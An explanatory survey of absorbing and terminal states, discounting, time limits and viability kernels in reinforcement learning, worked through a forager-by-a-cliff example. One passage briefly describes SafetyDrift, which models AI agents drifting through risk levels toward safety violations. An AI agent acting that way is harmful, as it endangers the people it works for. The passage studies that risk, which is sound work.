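# Avoiding Absorbing and Irreversible States as a Definition of Agent Viability in Reinforcement Learning

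## Absorbing, terminal and irreversible states in a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Most work in the field is about collecting more reward, but an agent can also reach a point where it can do nothing further, as when a walking robot falls and cannot get up, or an animal dies. Researchers model this as an absorbing state, one that every available action leads back to. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) base an account of agency on avoiding such states. The resulting definition of viability does not depend on metabolism or feeling, so it applies to a simulated figure as well as an animal.

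How useful this definition of viability is depends on which states count as absorbing or irreversible. The standard formalism represents an agent's death and a finished task in the same way, and careless software does the same with an episode cut off by the experimenter's time limit.

### The decision process and a four-state example

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, transition probabilities and rewards. At every time step the agent picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, point out that this is a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about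 the past that affects the future. For example, if a bridge weakens each time the agent crosses it, the state has to include how much the bridge has weakened.

They also define the agent narrowly. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so do an animal's muscles and skeleton. Damage to the body is therefore a change of state like any other.

The running example is a forager near a cliff, in a world with four states and deterministic transitions.

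| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | rest | Safe | 0 |
| Safe | work | Edge | 1 |
| Edge | retreat | Safe | 0 |
| Edge | grab | Sliding | 10 |
| Sliding | the only one | Dead | 0 |
| Dead | any | Dead | 0 |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Work at Safe, retreat at Edge" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin everywhere. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow from a given moment, with later rewards counting for less:

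G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. In this example γ = 0.9, so ten more steps of delay reduce a reward's weight to about 35% of what it was. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Most learning algorithms estimate these values and act on the estimates.

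If the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state, and not the state itself, the model is a partially observable MDP, and the forager would have to infer how close it is to the edge. This report also uses the entropy of a probability distribution, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out the distribution is, from zero when one outcome is certain to log n when n outcomes are equally likely.

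### States without an exit

Dead is an absorbing state because *every* action there leads back to it with probability one. A forager that always rests also stays at Safe for ever, but Safe is not absorbing because the forager could leave under a different policy.

A set of states is absorbing if no action leads out of it, though the agent may still move between states inside it. Sliding and Dead together form an absorbing set. The following terms come from the theory of Markov chains, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) summarise for this field in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. One state is accessible from another if the agent has a positive probability of reaching it in some number of steps. Two states communicate if each is accessible from the other. A set is closed if no state outside it is accessible from inside. These terms apply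 to an MDP once the policy is fixed, so Safe and Edge form a closed set if the forager never grabs, but not if it does. An absorbing set, as the term is used here, is closed under every policy.

An irreversible transition is a move after which no policy leads back to the earlier state. In the example, the grab is irreversible, but it leads to Sliding, which is not absorbing because the forager leaves it after a single step. An agent that only checked whether its next state was Dead would not rule out grabbing. But Sliding is already outside what control theorists call the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. An irreversible move may also do little harm, as when an agent goes through a one-way door into a room as good as the first.

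An MDP is communicating if, for every two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Nothing in such an MDP is irreversible. Dewanto and Gallagher instead assume for their own analysis that each policy leaves only one class of states in which the process can circulate for ever. The forager's world breaks that condition too, because under the policy that never grabs, Safe and Edge are one such class and Dead is another. Such assumptions simplify the mathematics of long-run averages, but they exclude any world in which an agent can either live for ever or die.

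Outside the formalism, irreversibility comes in degrees. Christov-Moore and colleagues make it proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change, so taking the lid off a glass jar is easier to reverse than smashing the jar. A terminal state is the limit at which no reasonable amount of time or energy is enough. The formal definition has no degrees, and a move counts as reversible if there is any chance of returning to the earlier state, however long that takes.

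A terminal state ends the agent's activity. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe it as a state in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer function. An MDP represents it as an absorbing state with a fixed value, usually zero. Formally, the dead forager still chooses actions, but they have no effect.

Whoever writes the model decides whether an event is terminal, and textbooks differ even on an empty battery. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects drinks cans for a reward of 1 each. If it searches on a low battery, it may run flat, in which case somebody rescues it, the reward is −3 and the battery is full again, so running flat is not terminal. In a code example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a battery level of zero ends the episode. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that terminality is relative to the agent. A state is terminal for an agent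 that can do nothing from there, even though outsiders may repair its parts. By this criterion, it is unclear whether running flat is terminal for the can collector, because its rescuers are so reliable that the rescue is part of the dynamics it could learn.

### Endings, resets and time limits

Many tasks fall into episodes, such as plays of a game or runs through a maze. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length varies with what both sides do. Other tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, are continuing and have no natural break. Sutton and Barto use one formula for both by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state that yields zero reward forever, so the value of the terminal state is always zero. For example, if an episode gives a reward of 1 three times and then ends, its rewards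 sum to 3, and the sum is the same when the sequence is written as an endless process: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 2.71 in both cases.

When an episode ends in a simulator, the program returns the agent to a starting state and begins the next episode. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) showed how to represent this without adding an absorbing state. Its example is a chain of three states with a reward of −1 per step and an exit at the right-hand end. The exit leads back to the first state, and the discount factor on that transition is zero. All later rewards are therefore multiplied by zero, so an agent that starts in the first state and keeps moving right receives a return of −3, the same as if the exit led to a zero-reward absorbing state.

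The return is therefore the same whether the agent dies permanently or is reset, but the difference matters greatly for learning. Resets give the agent thousands of further attempts, each of which can improve its policy, even though the objective in each attempt counts only the rewards from that attempt. Christov-Moore and colleagues emphasize this difference. Their terminal states allow no reset or continuation, whereas reaching the usual episodic kind is just another transition, which may mark success or failure.

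Setting the discount factor to zero in the wrong place can make an agent behave strangely. White simulated a taxi that had to carry a passenger between two platforms, with a cost for each step and a small extra cost for turning. When the discount factor was zero on the pick-up, the taxi delivered its passenger, though by a slightly wasteful route. White then attached the zero to the state of standing at the first platform with a passenger aboard. The taxi picked up the passenger, drove off one square, drove back, and repeated this indefinitely, because each return to the platform removed the cost of the remaining journey from the sum. Since a terminal state has a value of zero, an agent prefers it when the alternatives have negative value and avoids it when they have positive value. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change whether the agent seeks termination.

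Training episodes also stop because time runs out. Common simulated walking tasks have a default limit of 1,000 steps, as *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes. In some, such as Hopper (a one-legged jumper) and Humanoid, the episode also ends if the figure falls, while in HalfCheetah only the limit applies. A fall is a terminal state, but reaching the time limit usually is not, and confusing the two harms learning.

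After each step, many algorithms move their value estimate for the previous state towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. At a real termination no further reward can follow, so the target is only the reward received. An algorithm that uses this target at a time limit treats a healthy hopper in mid-stride as if no further reward can follow. The same posture also occurs early in episodes, when much more reward is still to come, so the estimate settles on an inaccurate average of the two cases. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) proposed continuing to bootstrap at time limits and stopping only at real terminations. With that change, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps,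 about two hours of simulated time. *Learning to Locomote* also reports significant improvements from the change, especially in Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the limit more often.

Standard software now distinguishes termination from truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library whose environments return separate signals for termination, which depends on the state, and truncation, which depends on elapsed time. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not separate them clearly. The paper illustrates the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, it does not matter that the car is about to crash just beyond it, but if crossing truncates the episode, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued. The more recent library *Jaxnasium* (2026) makes the same distinction.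 It also stores the last observation of each finished episode, because the automatic reset would otherwise replace it with the first observation of the next episode, and the algorithm could not bootstrap from it.

Sometimes the deadline is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues use a two-state problem to show how this can change the best policy. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where it receives a penalty of 1 at every step. Without a deadline, and with γ = 0.9, jumping is worth 1 − 9 = −8, so the agent should stay in A forever. If the episode ends after a known number of steps, the agent should stay in A until the last step and then jump. Their Hopper agent learned a similar strategy when given a 300-step task and an input showing the time remaining. It threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and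 the simulation stopped before it would have fallen.

For a task with a time limit to have the Markov property, the state must include the time remaining. The task then consists of copies of the original MDP, one for each remaining step, and every action moves the agent to the copy with one fewer step left. No policy can return the agent to an earlier copy, so every transition is irreversible, including the harmless ones, which makes irreversibility alone a poor indicator of danger.

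### Goals and deaths

Sutton and Barto note that winning and losing a game can lead to the same terminal state, differing only in the reward received on entering it. Much planning research deals with absorbing states that the agent is meant to reach. In *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Reachability Characterization from Mean First Passage Times*, Debnath, Liu and Sukhatme (2018) consider only problems where the agent can eventually reach a terminal state from every state. They speed up planning by steering the agent towards states with a low mean first passage time, the expected number of steps until arrival. In *Will it Blend?*, van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) add a virtual zero-reward state after an absorbing set of goals. They call a policy proper if the expected time it spends outside the goal set is bounded, whatever the starting state.

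The same mathematics applies when the absorbing state is death instead of a goal, but the preference between policies reverses. The mean first passage time becomes the agent's life expectancy, and a proper policy is one under which the agent is certain to die eventually. A forager that works and then grabs has a life expectancy of three steps from Safe. The policy of working and retreating is improper, so it is preferable if the aim is to keep the forager alive.

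In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), the task is to reach a target set before the process dies out, so the same process can stop in either success or extinction. The transition probabilities don't show which outcome is the success, so that label has to come from the reward or from a list that the designer supplies.

### The discount factor as a chance of survival

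Besides weighting delayed rewards, γ can be interpreted exactly as the probability that the process continues at each step. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever the agent does. The probability that it is still running after k steps is γᵏ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher draw this as an extra arrow from every state to a zero-reward absorbing state. They have in mind causes outside the agent's influence, such as weather that wrecks an engine or a person who shuts down a robot.

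The hazard is the probability of entering a terminal state at the next step, given survival so far. If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, γ = 0.9 means a constant hazard of 10%. The forager then collects ten rewards on average, counting the next one, and has about a 12% chance of lasting twenty steps.

Reading γ as a survival probability is mathematically sound, but it rarely explains why a particular γ has the value it has. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a plant that makes one decision an hour and has a 70% chance of running for twenty years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. Researchers in reinforcement learning seldom choose γ that way. Pardo and colleagues used 0.99 for their Hopper comparison. Read literally, that means an average life of a hundred steps, less than a second of simulated time, yet their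 method produced agents that hopped for two hours. In *Why wait?*, a comparison of discounting across several sciences, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) observe that reinforcement learning mostly sets γ for computational convenience. Evolutionary biology derives discounting from mortality and population growth, but by their account mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in humans and animals.

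A more serious limitation is that a constant γ implies the same chance of termination whatever the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it may misrepresent cases where termination depends on the state or the action. Those cases matter for viability because an agent cannot avoid a hazard that is the same everywhere. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) lets the probability of continuing vary. Each state and action has a continuation probability α, which multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an action with α = 0.5 earns half its reward, and the discount factor for that step falls to 0.45. In the paper's experiments, α falls exponentially with the size of a violation, for instance when a simulated walker exceeds a limit on joint torque.

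They distinguish this modelled termination from physical failure. A walker that strains a joint keeps walking but gets less credit for it. They develop two versions of termination. In the absorbing-state version, the calculation excludes all later decisions. In the virtual-termination version, it excludes only later rewards, so the controller continues to act and still incurs a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

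### What the plain reward maximiser does

The forager's problem is now easy to solve. Suppose it works at Safe, always retreats from Edge and never grabs. The Bellman equation gives

v(Safe) = 1 + 0.9 × v(Edge)

v(Edge) = 0 + 0.9 × v(Safe)

and so v(Edge) = 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74, while v(Safe) is about 5.26. Grabbing from Edge is worth 10, followed by zeros for ever. Postponing the grab does not help: to retreat, work once more and grab on the next visit is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9. From Safe, working is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and resting for a step first brings that down to 9. The best policy is to work and then grab, and the forager is dead after three steps.

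The forager's calculation is correct. It includes the endless zero rewards after the fall, and better information about the cliff would change nothing. On the survival reading, the forager has a 10% chance of dying at every step however well it behaves, and it gives up a stream of rewards with an expected total of 4.74 for a certain 10. Staying alive counts only through the rewards it makes possible, which here total less than half the reward for the grab.

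## Viability defined as continued avoidance of terminal states

We can also judge the forager only by whether it stays out of Dead, ignoring its reward. By that standard, working and retreating is an optimal policy, and so is resting at Safe forever. Christov-Moore and colleagues build such a standard from a small set of terms. Their paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiments of its own. They define their terms in words rather than formulas, so two readers could accept every definition and still disagree about which of two agents is more viable.

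### Mortality, integrity and health

In Christov-Moore and colleagues' account, an agent has three parts. Sensors turn the state of the world into an observation, a policy turns the observation into an intention, and actuators turn the intention into an action. Most simulations keep these parts fixed, apart from what the policy learns, so a simulated robot's camera never gets scratched. They call an agent *sensitive* to a state if that state changes how its sensors, policy or actuators work. Living organisms are sensitive in every part, while ordinary learning agents are slightly sensitive because rewards alter their policies. The paper lists ways to make a simulated agent more sensitive, such as a camera whose resolution depends on stored energy, motors that weaken with damage, or a memory that the simulator occasionally wipes.

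Sensitivity can help an agent as well as harm it, since an agent that nothing could alter couldn't adapt to drastic change. *Vulnerability* is the harmful side, the extent to which sensitivity may make a terminal state more likely. The paper also describes vulnerability as how easily a plausible disturbance could make an agent's future options shrink drastically. The two definitions differ slightly, because a well-cared-for prisoner has lost most options but may still live a long life.

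An agent is *mortal* if it faces terminal states that no outside reset will undo. *Integrity* is "the extent to which an agent avoids those states", and *health* is the likelihood that the agent keeps its integrity over some time horizon. An agent whose policy guarantees its integrity is maximally healthy, leaving aside causes of termination it cannot control, such as ageing.

The paper's table of terms defines integrity slightly differently, as the *ability* to avoid terminal states given the current condition of the sensors, actuators and policy. The two definitions differ when an agent survives by luck. A forager that crosses a minefield blindfolded and lives has avoided death but had very little ability to do so. The paper's text also treats integrity as compromised once no policy can prevent death, so the forager would lose its integrity on reaching Sliding, one step before Dead. If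 it grabs from Edge, its health over the next step is 0 if inevitable death counts as a loss of integrity, and 1 if only death counts. From here on, integrity means continued avoidance of terminal states, and the agent loses it on entering one. States from which death is inevitable but has not yet happened are unviable, meaning outside the viability kernel.

McShaffrey and Beer (2026) make a similar distinction for biological models in *Viability Space Decomposition*. They describe organisms by differential equations and limits on certain variables, such as a minimum concentration of some chemical. They use "dying" for a process that takes place during life and "death" for the moment when the organism crosses a limit. They call a starting condition asymptotically viable if the organism never crosses a limit from there, and transiently viable if it eventually does. The organism makes no choices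 in their equations, so the classification applies to an agent whose behaviour is already fixed. The viability kernel is broader because it includes every state from which at least one policy lets the agent survive.

### Four ways to measure survival

There are at least four ways to measure continued avoidance. The strictest is certain avoidance, which requires a policy to have zero probability of ever entering a terminal state. Maximal health is the same measure, but makes an exception for ageing. The second is health, the probability S(T) of still being alive after T steps. The third is expected lifetime, the mean number of steps until death, which equals S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + … The fourth is the long-run hazard, the level at which the hazard settles for agents that have already survived a long time.

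Three made-up policies show how much measures of viability can disagree. The steady policy has a 1% chance of entering a terminal state at every step. The single-risk policy has a 30% chance on its first step and none afterwards. The long shot has a 99% chance on its first step and a 0.1% chance at each later step.

| Measure | Steady | Single risk | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain avoidance for ever | fails | fails | fails |
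| Alive after 10 steps | 0.904 | 0.7 | 0.010 |
| Alive after 100 steps | 0.366 | 0.7 | 0.009 |
| Alive in the limit | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Expected lifetime in steps | 100 | infinite | 11 |
| Long-run hazard | 1% | 0 | 0.1% |

The steady policy is healthier than the single-risk policy over horizons of up to 35 steps and less healthy over longer ones, because 0.99ᵀ falls below 0.7 at T = 36. Which agent is healthier therefore depends on T, which Christov-Moore and colleagues do not specify.

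Expected lifetime doesn't need a horizon, but it is infinite for both a careful start and a reckless one if the survivors live for ever. The single-risk policy has an infinite expected lifetime because 70% of the agents that follow it never die, and the figure would still be infinite if the first risk were 99%. Long-run hazard doesn't depend on the start at all. By this measure, the long shot is better than the steady policy, although 99 in 100 of its agents die at once. Its survivors eventually outnumber the steady policy's, but only after about 509 steps, when roughly 0.6% of either group is left.

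For a machine with a job of known length, the obvious measure of viability seems to be the probability of avoiding terminal states for that long. For an agent with no end date, the long-run hazard, meaning the chance per step of entering a terminal state after surviving so far, is more informative, but only alongside a check on the early steps. Requiring certain avoidance is a good standard where a designer can meet it, but where no policy can, every policy fails and the standard can't distinguish between them.

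### When every policy ends in death

Many realistic agents are certain to fail eventually, even if they last a long time. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) simulated simple walkers on randomly uneven ground. On many kinds of random ground, including ground with normally distributed slopes, the walker is certain to meet a stretch rough enough to make it fall. Calling all such walkers unstable would be correct but not very useful, since some of them last for hundreds of thousands of steps. Byl and Tedrake borrow the term *metastable* from physics for a system that behaves steadily for a very long time but is certain to stop eventually.

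They merge every fallen posture into one absorbing state and calculate the expected lifetime m(i) from each state i in which the walker is still up:

m(i) = 1 + Σ T(i, j) m(j)

Here T(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and the sum runs over the states j in which the walker has not fallen. This is the Bellman equation with a reward of 1 per step and no discounting. One model is a rimless wheel with eight spokes around a central mass. The wheel tips downhill from spoke to spoke. On a slope that averages 8 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees from step to step, it lasts about 643,600 steps on average. The starting speed makes almost no difference, because its influence roughly halves with every step. A passive two-legged walker is far more fragile, and its expected lifetime falls from about 180,000 steps to about 20 when the standard deviation of the slope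 rises from 0.5 to 1 degree.

Once the wheel's starting speed no longer matters, its hazard is practically constant at about 1 in 643,600. Its expected lifetime is then one divided by that hazard, so the third and fourth measures agree. More generally, when a process is certain to end, the share of survivors in each state can settle into a fixed pattern called a quasi-stationary distribution. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) states that a process starting from this distribution loses the same fraction of survivors at every step, so survival falls geometrically, as it does under the steady policy above. Expected lifetime and long-run hazard disagree when the early steps are unusually dangerous, as they are for the long shot.

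Byl and Tedrake then searched for control policies that maximise expected lifetime, but they set γ to 0.9 to keep the values finite. Discounted lifetime is, strictly speaking, a fifth measure. With a reward of 1 for each step survived and γ = 0.9, the steady policy is worth about 9.1 and the single-risk policy 7, which reverses their order by expected lifetime.

The probability of reaching a terminal state within a few steps can be more informative than the long-run probability. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models AI agents that move between risk levels until they commit a safety violation, which it treats as an absorbing state. Every other state eventually leads to a violation with probability one, so the long-run probability can't be used to rank them. Over five steps, however, an agent at the "mild" level has a 46.3% chance of a violation, compared with 29.5% at "critical", so the labels put these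 two states in the wrong order of short-term risk. At each step, the mild agent has a 13% chance of jumping straight to a violation, while the critical agent has a 93% chance of staying at its level. Part of the reversal comes from the mix of tasks, since mild states were over-represented in research and communication tasks, all of which ended in violations.

Maximising reward can lead an agent to minimise its long-run hazard, in a limit where later rewards count for more than earlier ones. Champagnat and Claisse (2016), in *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions*, prove this for controlled populations that are certain to die out, a setting that includes the management of an endangered species. The controller collects rewards only while the population survives. The weight on later rewards can grow exponentially, and the total stays finite as long as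 the weight grows more slowly than the probability of survival falls. As the growth rate approaches the lowest hazard that any policy can achieve, the best policies are those with that hazard, and the rewards only decide among them. Ordinary discounting pushes the agent away from minimising hazard because it gives later rewards less weight.

### Irreversible moves that are not fatal

A simpler rule that would also keep an agent alive is never to make a move that cannot be undone. Entering a terminal state is such a move, so in a deterministic world an agent that can follow the rule stays out of terminal states. However, the rule is too restrictive because it also forbids many moves that do not enter a terminal state.

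Going through the one-way door between two equally good rooms does not reduce the agent's survival by any of the four measures, because both rooms lie inside the viability kernel. The rule would still keep the agent in the first room forever. If the agent could stay alive only by eating food that does not grow back, no policy could satisfy the rule, though many policies might keep the agent alive for a long time.

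*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes the same objection using the example of an omelette. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot break eggs, however large the reward for cooking. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, but if it depends only on whether the agent can return to its starting state, it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Such a penalty can also give the agent a reason to interfere with what others are doing. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

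Christov-Moore and colleagues grade irreversibility by the cost of undoing a change, which seems a natural fix. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines this cost precisely for planning problems in which an action may have several outcomes of unknown probability. An action's *weak* budget is the highest cost, across its possible outcomes, of undoing it if the recovery goes well. Its *strong* budget is the cost if the recovery goes as badly as it can.

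Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, because a single action restores the earlier state whether the attempt worked or the item sold out. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12, because if the item has shipped, the agent must return it, search for it again and put it back in the cart. The order has no finite strong budget, since the item may keep selling out while the agent tries to restore the cart. They suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking actions like this.

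A budget of this kind distinguishes the cart from the order, but not the one-way door from death, because neither of those has a finite budget. They differ in the second dimension that Christov-Moore and colleagues mention, the width of the region to which the agent's future actions are confined. An agent that has gone through the door can still act within a whole room, while a terminal state has no width.

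Relative reachability, a measure proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, captures part of this difference. It is the average loss in the reachability of all states, compared with what the agent could have reached by doing nothing. Suppose each room has ten states, all reachable from one another, and the agent can enter a single Dead state from either room. A state counts as reachable no matter how many steps it takes to get there. Going through the door then makes the first room's ten states unreachable, out of 21 in total, for a penalty of about 0.48. Dying in the first room makes all twenty room states unreachable, for a penalty of about 0.95. The measure correctly penalizes death more, but the harmless door still gets half the penalty of dying because every lost state counts, whether or not the agent has any use for it.

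### Telling death from success

Avoiding terminal states makes sense as a goal only if those states are deaths. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) models a course of treatment with two kinds of terminal state, positive and negative outcomes, which can differ only in the reward for entering them. An agent that avoided every terminal state would try to keep the patient in treatment forever. The paper also defines rescue states, from which some sequence of treatments reaches a positive outcome with probability one. A patient can still leave a rescue state if the treatment is wrong, but cannot leave a dead end under any treatment. In this model the agent chooses the treatments, so a patient's death is a failure of the agent's task, not the agent's own death.

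Christov-Moore and colleagues' requirement that the agent's parts no longer function would exclude successes, since a chess program still works after it wins. But a transition table doesn't record whether the agent's parts still function.

Their formal definition, a state from which no other state is reachable, has a different problem. They insist that an embodied agent is part of its environment, so the state includes the weather and the other animals as well as the agent. The weather still changes after the agent dies, so by this definition the world has not entered an absorbing state. The usual solution is to merge all the states in which the agent is dead into one, as Byl and Tedrake do with fallen postures. McShaffrey and Beer achieve the same effect by deleting the dead organism's variables while the rest of the model keeps running. Both methods require the modeller to know beforehand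 which states are deaths. Byl and Tedrake, for instance, count their rimless wheel as having failed when it is too slow to complete another step.

An agent's loss of influence cannot replace such a list, because an agent can lose its influence without dying. Empowerment is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, equate zero empowerment with the agent's death. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that a terminal state is *sufficient* for zero empowerment, and only this weaker claim holds up. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence on the next hour but wakes up afterwards. The forager has none at Sliding, where it has only one action, but it is not yet dead. A longer horizon rules out the patient's case but not that of a finished chess game, in which no further move has any effect.

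The result also depends on what the agent can sense. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that limited sensors lower an agent's estimate of its own empowerment, because the estimate leaves out effects the agent cannot perceive. In the extreme case, a robot that has lost its only sensor would be classified as dead even if it could still drive around the room.

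Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, avoid listing states in another way, by defining death as the point at which the environment stops supplying observations and rewards. If the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is its probability of dying at that step. They prove that every policy has the same value under this definition as under the usual one, which uses an absorbing death-state, provided the reward in that state is zero. A value-maximising agent can therefore plan around death without representing it explicitly. The definition still doesn't distinguish death from success, because a game that ends in victory also stops supplying observations.

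Under the definition so far, someone has to specify which terminal states count as deaths. The formalism does not determine this, but the choice is not entirely arbitrary, because whether a robot is broken is a matter of fact.

Candia-Rivera's *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) defines viability without terminal states, as keeping internal variables such as energy, temperature and mechanical strain within bounded ranges. An agent can leave these ranges without entering a terminal state, as when a robot overheats and then cools down. It may also be within every range when it can no longer avoid a terminal state, for example just after driving off a cliff.

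### Repair, suspension and copies

When people can repair and restart an agent, it is harder to say whether a stop is final. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes permanent death from suspension, in which somebody stops the agent for repairs or updates and later restarts it. For the agent, a suspension resembles a coma. When it wakes, it makes sense of the changed situation from what it observed before and after. An agent that has only ever been suspended has no experience of a permanent stop to learn from. It also can't distinguish the two at the moment of stopping, because the difference depends on whether someone later restarts it.

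To settle such cases, Christov-Moore and colleagues call a state terminal if no continuation is possible for the agent within its own world model. Whether a state is terminal then depends on what the agent believes. A delivery robot that doesn't know about its repair crew would count a flat battery as death, but would stop doing so once it learned of the crew, even though neither the battery nor the crew had changed. It seems better to treat the crew, like the can collector's rescuers, as part of the transition probabilities. If the crew restarts a flat robot with probability 0.2 at each step, a flat battery is a setback but not a terminal state. If the crew eventually gives up and scraps the robot, the scrapping is the terminal state. The drawbacks are that the designer needs to know how reliable the crew is, and that any lasting chance of repair, however slim, makes a state formally non-terminal.

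When a policy can be copied, its viability depends on whether the agent is a body or the policy itself, which better transition probabilities cannot settle. Suppose a program controls two identical robots, each with an independent 1% hazard per step. The chance that a particular robot is still running after 100 steps is 0.366, and the chance that at least one is running is 0.598. The first figure is the agent's health if the agent is a body, and the second if it is the policy. The definition also affects behaviour, because sacrificing one robot to save the other can be a good move if the objective counts rewards received by either, but is simply death if it counts only the rewards that reach the sacrificed robot. Christov-Moore and colleagues define an agent as a policy together with its sensors and actuators, which favours counting bodies, but a policy that moves into a new body after the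 old one fails does not fit either count well.

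## Viability as a safety constraint

A forager that only maximises reward grabs the food and dies. To prevent this, control theorists usually leave the reward unchanged and restrict the policies. They list the states that the agent must never enter, work out which actions make entering them inevitable, and forbid those actions. The agent then pursues its task with the actions that remain. This approach treats survival as a limit on what the agent may do rather than something it maximises, and the same limit applies whatever the task.

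The mathematics comes from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in 1976. He started from the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*, taking chance to mean the many ways a system may evolve from its present state and necessity to mean the constraints it must respect at every moment. *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, which Aubin co-wrote, assigns each state x a set of possible velocities and defines a region as viable if, from every point in it, at least one possible evolution stays in the region forever. This definition concerns whether the system *can* survive and doesn't specify how the surviving path is selected. In reinforcement learning, the policy selects it.

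### From the failure set to the viability kernel

The designer first specifies a failure set, the states the agent must never enter. For the forager, this set contains only Dead. As before, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for ever, here with probability one. A state-action pair is viable if the state is in the kernel and the action is certain to lead to a state in the kernel.

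An agent can stay out of the failure set without being able to reach its goal. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr, et al., 2019) gives the example of a walking robot with obstacles blocking the path to its destination. The robot can't get there, but it can stay on its feet indefinitely, so it is inside the viability kernel.

The viability kernel is easy to compute in a small environment, even though its definition refers to every policy and an endless future. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) uses an algorithm that trims a list of state-action pairs. The list starts with every pair that does not lead directly into the failure set. The algorithm then finds the states that still have at least one pair on the list, deletes every pair that leads to any other state, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

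In the forager's world, the only action at Sliding leads to Dead, so the initial list of state-action pairs excludes that action. Sliding then has no pairs left, and the algorithm removes it. The pair (Edge, grab) leads to Sliding, so the algorithm removes that pair next. Edge stays because the forager can still retreat from it, and the next pass removes nothing. The kernel consists of Safe and Edge, and the viable pairs are (Safe, rest), (Safe, work) and (Edge, retreat).

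Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the same procedure as a recursion on sets of states:

K₀ = all states outside the failure set

Kₙ₊₁ = the states in Kₙ with an action that leads into Kₙ with probability one

Kₙ contains the states from which the agent can be certain of avoiding failure for at least n more steps, so Sliding is in K₀ but not in K₁. With finitely many states, the procedure eventually ends, because every round before the last removes at least one state. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets also converge to the kernel in continuous worlds, under some technical conditions on the actions and transitions. The limit is the largest set of safe states in which the agent can remain forever. It contains every smaller set of this kind, because each state in such a set has an action that keeps the agent inside the set,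 so the procedure never removes it.

Viability kernels are difficult to compute for large systems. Heim and Spröwitz applied their algorithm to a simple model of a runner, a point mass bouncing on a springy leg. The state is a single number, the height at the top of each bounce as a share of total energy, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. Even this model used a grid of 800 by 800 state-action pairs. The number of grid points multiplies with each added variable, and they estimate that more efficient approximations can handle up to six to ten dimensions. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) describes the kernel as useful to a decision maker but not easy to compute in general. For larger systems, researchers estimate the kernel from data.

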